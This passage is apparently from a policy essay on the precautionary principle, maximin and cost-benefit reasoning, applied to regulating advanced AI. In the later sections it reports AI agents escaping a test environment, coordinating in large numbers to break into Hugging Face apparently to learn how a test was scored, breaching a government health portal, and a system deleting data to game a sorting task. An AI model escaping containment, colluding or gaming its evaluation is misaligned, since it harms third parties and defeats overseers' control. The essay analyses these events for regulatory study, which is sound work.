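There may also be a case for focusing on worst outcomes that doesn't depend on the probabilities being unknown. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes ambiguity aversion from risk avoidance, the idea that people should give more weight to worse scenarios even when they know the probabilities. It argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. If so, defenders of precaution could accept Friedman's view and still give extra weight to catastrophe, as Sunstein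 does with the catastrophe premium.

### How rare it is

The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that Knightian uncertainty exists but rarely matters to regulators. They usually deal with repeated hazards, such as unsafe food or air pollution, for which they have records. When they can't give a single probability, they can often give a range, or estimate how likely various probabilities are to be correct. Sunstein largely agrees, and says regulators usually face, at worst, bounded uncertainty with a manageable range. He still thinks "exotic cases do arise" and that people are living with some of them now.

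A danger's probabilities can also be partly known. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but lists four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is bad enough, given its probability, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify eliminating it. The other two involve Knightian uncertainty and "fat tails", where extreme outcomes are much more common than under a bell curve.

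The American stock market shows how large the difference can be. Phillips-Robins reports that the S&P 500's biggest monthly rise between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3% and its biggest fall was 26.4%. If monthly changes had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the biggest rise would have been about 16% and the biggest fall about 15%. Farber (2012) explains in *Uncertainty* that a fat tail can turn risk into uncertainty because extreme events are so rare that the data contain few or none of them. Analysts may know the usual range of outcomes well and still have little idea how likely a disaster is. The fourth objection is therefore weaker for catastrophes than for regulation in general, because the probabilities of the worst outcomes are the hardest to measure.

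### What people choose

According to Sunstein, surveys provide some evidence that people who don't know the probabilities follow the Principle of Insufficient Reason. Someone who follows that principle gives the best outcome as much weight as the worst, whereas someone who follows maximin considers only the worst.

Other research suggests that people care about worst cases without giving them absolute priority. In experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, participants chose principles for distributing goods and services. Most rejected both maximizing the average and Rawls's principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. They preferred to raise the average while guaranteeing everyone a decent minimum. Sunstein takes this as indirect support for a limited use of maximin in regulation.

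Such findings show what people believe, which may have little to do with what is rational. Formal work on maximin hasn't settled the matter either, and Sunstein concludes that the rule remains a candidate for rational choice under uncertainty. But the philosopher Martin Peterson has proved that precautionary principles conflict with other conditions on rational choice. Some defenders of precaution replied that these impossibility results don't apply when probabilities are unknown or values can't be compared. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* extends the results and argues that versions of them do apply in those cases.

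### Sunstein's two questions

Sunstein proposes deciding whether to use maximin by asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities.

He illustrates this with a choice between two options, which one could call cautious and bold:

| Option | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
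|---|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 10 | −5 |
| Bold | 15 | −6 |

Maximin favours the cautious option because its worst outcome, −5, is better than the bold option's, −6. But choosing it means giving up a possible 15 for a possible 10. If the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters, the bold option may be more sensible. If −6 means death and −5 means an injury, the cautious option looks much better.

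In another of Sunstein's examples, regulators must decide whether to ban a new technology. Compared with a ban, allowing it could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, since that avoids the possible loss. Sunstein thinks regulators might reasonably allow the technology if losing $10 million would not be very serious, and that maximax might even be the better rule in such cases.

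### The α-precautionary principle

The two questions identify what to compare but not how much weight each answer should get. Farber offers a formula for this, which he calls the α-precautionary principle. The decision-maker weights the value of the worst case by α, which is between 0 and 1, and the value of the best case by 1 − α, then adds the weighted values. Only the worst case counts when α is 1, which is ordinary maximin, and only the best case counts when α is 0, which is maximax.

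In Sunstein's example, the options score as follows:

- Cautious: 10(1 − α) − 5α = 10 − 15α
- Bold: 15(1 − α) − 6α = 15 − 21α

The cautious option wins only if 10 − 15α is greater than 15 − 21α, so α must exceed 5/6, or about 83%. Someone who gave the best and worst cases equal weight would choose the bold option, which scores 4.5 compared with 2.5 for the cautious one. In the regulatory example, the government would allow the new technology unless α exceeded about 99.5%.

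Farber likes this method because it requires only three judgments, which politicians and the public can understand: the best case worth considering, the worst, and how pessimistic to be. He thinks it supports a high degree of precaution on climate change, where the worst case is terrible and the best case is only that warming does little harm. For nanotechnology, which might also bring new cancer treatments or clean water, he thinks it supports milder measures: safety research and limits on public exposure, without stopping development.

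His climate calculation shows how much the choice of worst case matters. He supposes that warming could either destroy $1,000 trillion of value or bring a benefit of $1 trillion. Even if the worst case gets a weight (α) of only 0.01, the weighted loss is about $9 trillion. He bases the $1,000 trillion on an estimate of total future world consumption, but that estimate was 10^16 dollars, or $10,000 trillion. With the correct figure, the weighted loss would be about $99 trillion. Reasonable people could disagree about the size of the worst case by at least the same factor of ten.

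Farber intends α to express an attitude, a balance between hope and fear. A sceptic about Knightian uncertainty could say that it is just a probability, because with two outcomes the arithmetic is the same as giving the worst case a probability of α. Farber suggests that a central office could set standard values of α for government agencies. An explicit α makes the value judgment visible, but the formula doesn't show which α is right.

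People can also measure the losses from caution as regret. Under the minimax regret rule, they compare each outcome with the best they could have achieved in the same circumstances, and choose the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, prove unnecessary or fail, and would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. The worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so maximin favours doing nothing. But doing nothing when the treatment would have worked means a regret of 7, while using it needlessly or in vain means a regret of only 5, so minimax regret favours treatment, even though it is also a cautious rule.

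### Comparing outcomes and paying for precautions

Sunstein's test and Farber's formula both require people to say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, while maximin requires only a ranking. If regulators know that −6 is worse than −5 but not by how much, they can't tell whether avoiding the −6 is worth giving up a chance of 15. The economist David Kelsey used this point to defend maximin. Critics complain that the rule sacrifices large gains for small improvements, but if people can only rank outcomes, "large" and "small" have no meaning. Sunstein answers that regulators can usually make rough comparisons of size, but he admits that they sometimes can't, for example when comparing a pandemic's catastrophic losses with the losses from spending huge sums to control it.

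Maximin becomes still harder to apply when there are many dangers. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards with unknown probabilities. It also faces an equal number of lesser hazards, some extremely bad, with known probabilities of up to 90%. It can eliminate any hazard at a high cost. Under maximin, it would spend its money on the potential catastrophes first. Eliminating even one of them might leave no money to prevent the extremely bad events that will probably happen, and the society could end up in poverty.

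Farber's formula doesn't avoid this problem unless α is very small. If α is 0.5, and 20 uncertain hazards could each cause a loss of $1 trillion or no loss, society should be willing to spend $500 billion on each, or $10 trillion in total. So the limit on total cost that Sunstein sets when probabilities are known is at least as important when they aren't.

Some dangers can't be eliminated. Phillips-Robins points out, for example, that no policy can rule out a catastrophic pandemic. Since the worst case is the same under every policy, a government following maximin has no reason to prefer one policy to another. Better surveillance or more vaccine factories might make the disaster less likely, but this doesn't count as an improvement under maximin, which ignores likelihood. A government that considered likelihood could prefer these measures without knowing exact probabilities, as long as it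 had reason to think they would reduce the danger.

### When maximin makes most sense

Sunstein concluded in 2024 that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, neither option offers hugely greater gains, and following the rule doesn't lead to extremely large losses. This is looser than Rawls's second condition, because it allows people to care about what they give up as long as the sacrifice isn't too great. When the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to "wait and learn", Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, even if people end up taking too many precautions.

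Sunstein also warns that precautions can prevent "miracles", extraordinarily large benefits with a low or unknown probability. They may be the mirror image of worst-case scenarios, and maximin gives them no weight. When the same technology might bring either a miracle or a catastrophe, and nobody knows the probability of either, the benefits lost to a ban could far exceed the spending and lost profits that regulators can measure. Sunstein offers no simple rule for the hardest cases and says that decision theory can't supply the judgment they require.

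## Applying the principle to advanced AI

In his 2024 article, Sunstein asks whether the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. People who derive probabilities from past frequencies can't answer, and he doubts that anyone else has a sound basis for a number. He also distrusts the argument that AI will be safe because earlier inventions were.

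Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios, as maximin seems to recommend, would also forfeit "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". He still names AI among the dangers that can justify strong protective measures when it would be imprudent to wait and learn. He doesn't say whether waiting is imprudent for AI, or which measures he would support. His newer book, *Imperfect Oracle*, is about what AI can and can't predict. In a podcast episode about the book, Scaling Laws' *Cass Sunstein on What AI Can and Cannot Do* (2025), he discussed when people should trust algorithms over their own judgment, which is a separate question from how to guard against an AI catastrophe.

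Applying his principle to AI therefore takes some reconstruction. An argument for regulation needs four premises:

1. Advanced AI could realistically kill millions of people, or everyone.
2. The probability of such a catastrophe is unknown, or it is known and not small.
3. The worst outcome of regulating AI is much less bad than the worst outcome of leaving it unregulated.
4. Regulation doesn't sacrifice too much.

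"Regulation" here could mean anything from a reporting requirement to a worldwide ban, so someone may accept the argument for one measure and reject it for another.

### Could AI kill millions of people?

In the usual account of how AI could kill everyone, people fail to solve two problems. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, call these the alignment problem, which is giving an AI system goals that match human ones, and the control problem, which is being able to correct or stop it. A system with good goals would behave well even if nobody could control it, and people could fix bad goals in a system they could control. The catastrophe happens when a very capable system has bad goals and nobody can stop it, because people may not get a chance to try again.

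The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047, saying it was about "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality". The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Events in 2026 made that claim harder to defend. By late August, according to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the evaluator METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

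So developers can lose control of AI agents, and the agents can work together in ways nobody authorised. But the break-in killed nobody, and the claim that agents able to break into computers could also kill millions still rests on argument. The amount of evidence needed to call a danger "realistic" depends partly on the stakes. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) uses its title as a slogan for the idea that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. A low bar is reasonable for investigating a danger, but regulators can't use it to decide how much to spend on reducing that danger.

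### Can governments act on a risk they can't quantify?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in 2024 that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of extinction risk. In their view, extinction caused by AI is so unlike any past event that history provides no basis for estimating its probability. They also argued that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

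In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson replied that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. Governments have acted on pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without precise probabilities. He thinks governments should follow maximin when a new technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe.

Tokson also argues that experts have some basis for estimating extinction risk, because they can combine three probabilities: that someone builds AI more capable than humans, that its goals conflict with human interests, and that it then drives humanity extinct. Each has partial precedents. AI already beats people at chess and Go, a system trained for fast data sorting learned to delete the data because that was fastest, and humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its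 historical level.

The method gives an imprecise estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three probabilities could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Multiplying them gives a risk of extinction between 0.1% and 12.5%. This is bounded uncertainty in Sunstein's terms, and even 0.1% of 8 billion people is 8 million expected deaths. But if estimates like these are good enough to use, governments can rely on expected value and don't need maximin. If they aren't, the true probability could be far below 0.1%, and Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly ask why people should give up anything valuable because of it.

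Their position has since developed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the idea that it is a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They still expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence. Sunstein counts building resilience as a precaution, so their disagreement with Tokson is now partly about which precautions to take.

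Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the most advanced AI poses harms whose probabilities are unknown, and that nobody can even list all the possible harms, which is what Sunstein calls ignorance. Drug regulators, by contrast, know what liver damage looks like and mainly have to find out how often a drug causes it. *Dark Speculation* proposes that one group write detailed disaster scenarios while insurers independently estimate the probability and cost of each, with both groups repeating the process. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The government once asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

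Regulators who don't know all the ways AI could cause a catastrophe will have more trouble choosing precautions than identifying the worst case. Extinction is the worst outcome however it happens, so they can identify it without knowing every route to it. But a precaution has to block particular routes, and a rule against AI-designed viruses would not prevent extinction by a route nobody has imagined.

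The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that whether the probability of catastrophe is small also depends on whether one assesses AI systems separately or together. She uses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, which are abrupt events like a nuclear war, and accumulative risks, which build up as AI gradually weakens connected institutions until a shock makes them collapse, as in a financial crisis. One more AI system may add very little to either kind of risk. Suppose that 1,000 releases each add a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction, for a total of about 1%. A precautionary principle that applies only above a certain probability could permit each release but forbid all of them together. The principle does not specify which way to assess them, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to focus on the short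 term.

Expected value avoids this problem because it has no threshold. A one-in-100,000 chance of killing 8 billion people equals 80,000 expected deaths, which is serious even for a single release. However, using expected value requires someone to estimate how much risk each release adds.

### What would regulation give up?

Regulation has worst cases too. AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a post from an American free-market think tank, recommends comparing the worst case of releasing a technology with the worst case of withholding it, including the benefits people would miss. Phillips-Robins points out that AI might design cures for humanity's worst diseases or might destroy humanity. If one of those diseases could wipe everyone out, extinction is the worst case with or without regulation, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. The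 premise that regulating has a much milder worst case is therefore plausible for rules that let medical research continue, but doubtful for a general ban.

The legal scholar John McGinnis disputes the premise that regulation sacrifices little. In his chapter *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), quoted by Druzin and colleagues, he finds "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks". He argues that the benefits of AI are certain while experts don't agree that the danger exists, so governments should wait until they know more. Tokson accepts that regulation would be unjustified if the lost benefits probably outweighed the harms. He and McGinnis differ mainly about how large those benefits and harms are and whether waiting is safe.

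In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that some safety policies would reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation. If they are right, McGinnis's objection doesn't apply to those policies. But even a policy with little effect on innovation fails if it doesn't reduce the danger. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) describe the effectiveness of legal measures against AI catastrophes as uncertain. They surveyed 24 experts to identify the most promising measures.

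In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, the economist Kim Kaivanto (2025) compares two mistakes regulators can make, which are blocking a technology that should have gone ahead and allowing one that shouldn't have. In his model, they should block it if the expected loss from wrongly blocking is small enough relative to the expected loss from wrongly allowing, and allow it if that ratio is large enough. In between, they should wait and monitor. If science can't distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones at all, the middle range disappears, and regulators should avoid the mistake with the higher expected loss.

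Kaivanto favours regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under supervision for a limited time and on a limited scale, so that mistakes do little harm while everyone learns. This fits McGinnis's advice to wait for more knowledge. But a sandbox works only if the systems stay within its limits, and the July break-in began when agents got out of a test environment.

### Do states have a duty to regulate AI?

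Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to act on AI risk. In their view, the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law that protects human life as well as the environment. It requires states to take precautions against plausible risks even without scientific certainty. Courts could then enforce this duty through the right to life in human rights treaties. Because those treaties bind states and not companies, states would have to regulate the companies that develop AI.

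The claim about general international law is the most doubtful step. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only "a trend" towards making precaution part of customary law. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to accept that it reversed the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills. None of the rulings that Druzin and colleagues rely on is about AI. Their more modest claim, that precaution helps states defend restrictions they choose to impose, is better supported. In a dispute over asbestos, for example, the WTO's Appellate Body allowed governments to rely on a respected minority of scientists.

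They would also shift the burden of proof to developers and keep AI products off the market until people fully understand the potential harms, including the threat to humanity's existence. They admit that this reading of the principle lacks sufficient international support. It is also very close to the strong precautionary principle and has the same flaw, because nobody can fully understand the effects of keeping AI off the market either.

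Yet they present Sunstein as an ally. Citing his *Laws of Fear*, they write that for catastrophic risks he advocates only cost-effectiveness analysis (finding the cheapest way to reach a chosen goal), not cost-benefit analysis. McGinnis cites the same book against regulating AI, and they have a point against him, because the book's Anti-Catastrophe Principle supports precautions when the probability of catastrophe is unknown. But their reading doesn't fit Sunstein's fuller statements. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* makes total cost a limit on precautions, even against catastrophe. The 2024 article proposes using a rough cost-benefit analysis, without probabilities, to decide whether to follow maximin. Cost-effectiveness analysis can't settle that question, because it takes the goal as given.

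### A break-even example

At $6 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $48,000 trillion. A hypothetical rule costing $10 billion would then break even if it reduced the probability of extinction by about one in 4.8 million.

If the rule also delays medical advances that would have saved one million lives, its cost rises by $6 trillion, and it has to reduce the probability of extinction by about one in 8,000 to break even. That is 600 times the reduction required when the only cost is the $10 billion that companies and regulators spend. McGinnis is therefore right to focus on lost benefits, although a one-in-8,000 reduction may still be achievable if the risk is close to 10%.

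The result can also reverse if the rule creates another catastrophic risk. Setting aside the medical delay, suppose the $10 billion rule reduces the probability of extinction from AI by one in a million, a benefit of $48 billion. Suppose it also leaves the world less prepared for pandemics, raising the probability of extinction from a pandemic by nine in ten million. The net reduction is then one in ten million, worth $4.8 billion, which is less than the rule costs. If the increase were eleven in ten million, the rule would make extinction more likely, and nobody can measure the difference between nine and eleven in ten million.

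The break-even reduction also depends on the value placed on extinction. Phillips-Robins cites Posner's minimum estimate of $600 trillion, which would make the break-even reduction for a $10 billion rule one in 60,000 instead of one in 4.8 million. Either value is large enough that a remote chance of preventing extinction can outweigh the near-certainty of saving thousands of lives from air pollution. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. By the same reasoning, regulators might have had to ban particle accelerators because some scientists suggested a tiny chance that one would destroy the Earth.

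Phillips-Robins replies that the larger a claimed benefit is, the more regulators should suspect an error in the estimate. An estimate that a policy will save ten lives may be plausible, but an estimate that it will save billions suggests a mistake. In some statistical models, this doubt grows so fast that a policy's expected value falls as its claimed benefit rises. This argument is a good reason to distrust a calculation based on an invented one-in-a-million figure, but it is weaker when there is independent evidence of the danger, such as repeated failures to contain AI agents.

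### Catastrophic risk in American regulatory guidance

To deal with such fragile results, Phillips-Robins proposed amending Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on how federal agencies analyse regulations. Agencies would calculate the costs and benefits of policies that affect catastrophic risks, but would also have to give a convincing argument in words. He rejects the precautionary principle, so the amendment would not have added Sunstein's maximin version to the guidance. Because the circular covers only formal rulemaking, he also proposed an executive order requiring agencies to report each year on the catastrophic risks relevant to their work.

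The government revised Circular A-4 in 2023. LawAI, which published Phillips-Robins's proposal, commented on a draft that dealt with catastrophic risk in a footnote. But according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the budget office rescinded the new version in February 2025 and reinstated the one from 2003. The 2003 text suggests that agencies consider deferring a decision when they lack data, but warns that delay also has costs. Agencies dealing with AI must therefore decide for themselves when waiting becomes too dangerous.

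### Disclosure, audits and a halt

American states have begun with low-cost measures. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which applies to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million, will require similar frameworks from January 2027 and incident reports within 72 hours.

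If such a law cost $100 million and delayed nothing important, it would break even by reducing the probability of extinction by one in 480 million. People who disagree greatly about AI risk could accept it. McGinnis's objection has little force here because developers can keep building, and the reports would give governments the knowledge he wants them to wait for.

The reports may not arrive. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June 2026, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that American state laws may be poorly equipped for events like the Hugging Face break-in and that the European reporting duty also has important limits. Closing these gaps would cost little,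 so the principle supports doing it.

Independent audits cost more. Illinois will require them every year from 2028 under SB 315, which Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to do so. An audit still lets development continue, so the likely sacrifice is modest. Its value depends on whether auditors can distinguish a dangerous system from a safe one, which would give regulators grounds for stopping one system without stopping the rest. Otherwise, the audit adds expense and perhaps false confidence.

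Halting development would require a very large sacrifice. Suppose that a year's halt would delay advances that would have saved 10 million lives. To save as many lives in expectation, it would have to reduce the probability of extinction by one in 800, even before counting any other loss. Among people who think the halt would remove a tenth of the risk, those who put the risk at 10% expect a reduction of one in 100 and should support it, while those who put it at 0.1% expect a reduction of one in 10,000 and should oppose it. The choice therefore depends on the disputed probability of extinction, which hardly matters for disclosure.

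The effect of halting AI development also depends on who stops. In March 2023, industry leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, but no pause followed. Druzin and colleagues describe fierce competition between American and Chinese developers and falling barriers to building AI. A halt in one country would give up many of the benefits without ruling out the worst case, and it might let less careful developers take the lead. A worldwide halt could reduce the risk further, but only if governments could enforce it and researchers used the time to make AI safer.

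A narrower option is to halt only the systems that prove dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues discuss Holden Karnofsky's proposal for "if-then" commitments, under which a developer would shut down a model that showed specified dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. This would sacrifice far less than a general halt. But developers would have to know in advance which capabilities to test for, and Carpenter and colleagues point out that it is hard to say even what an AI-designed biological weapon would look like.
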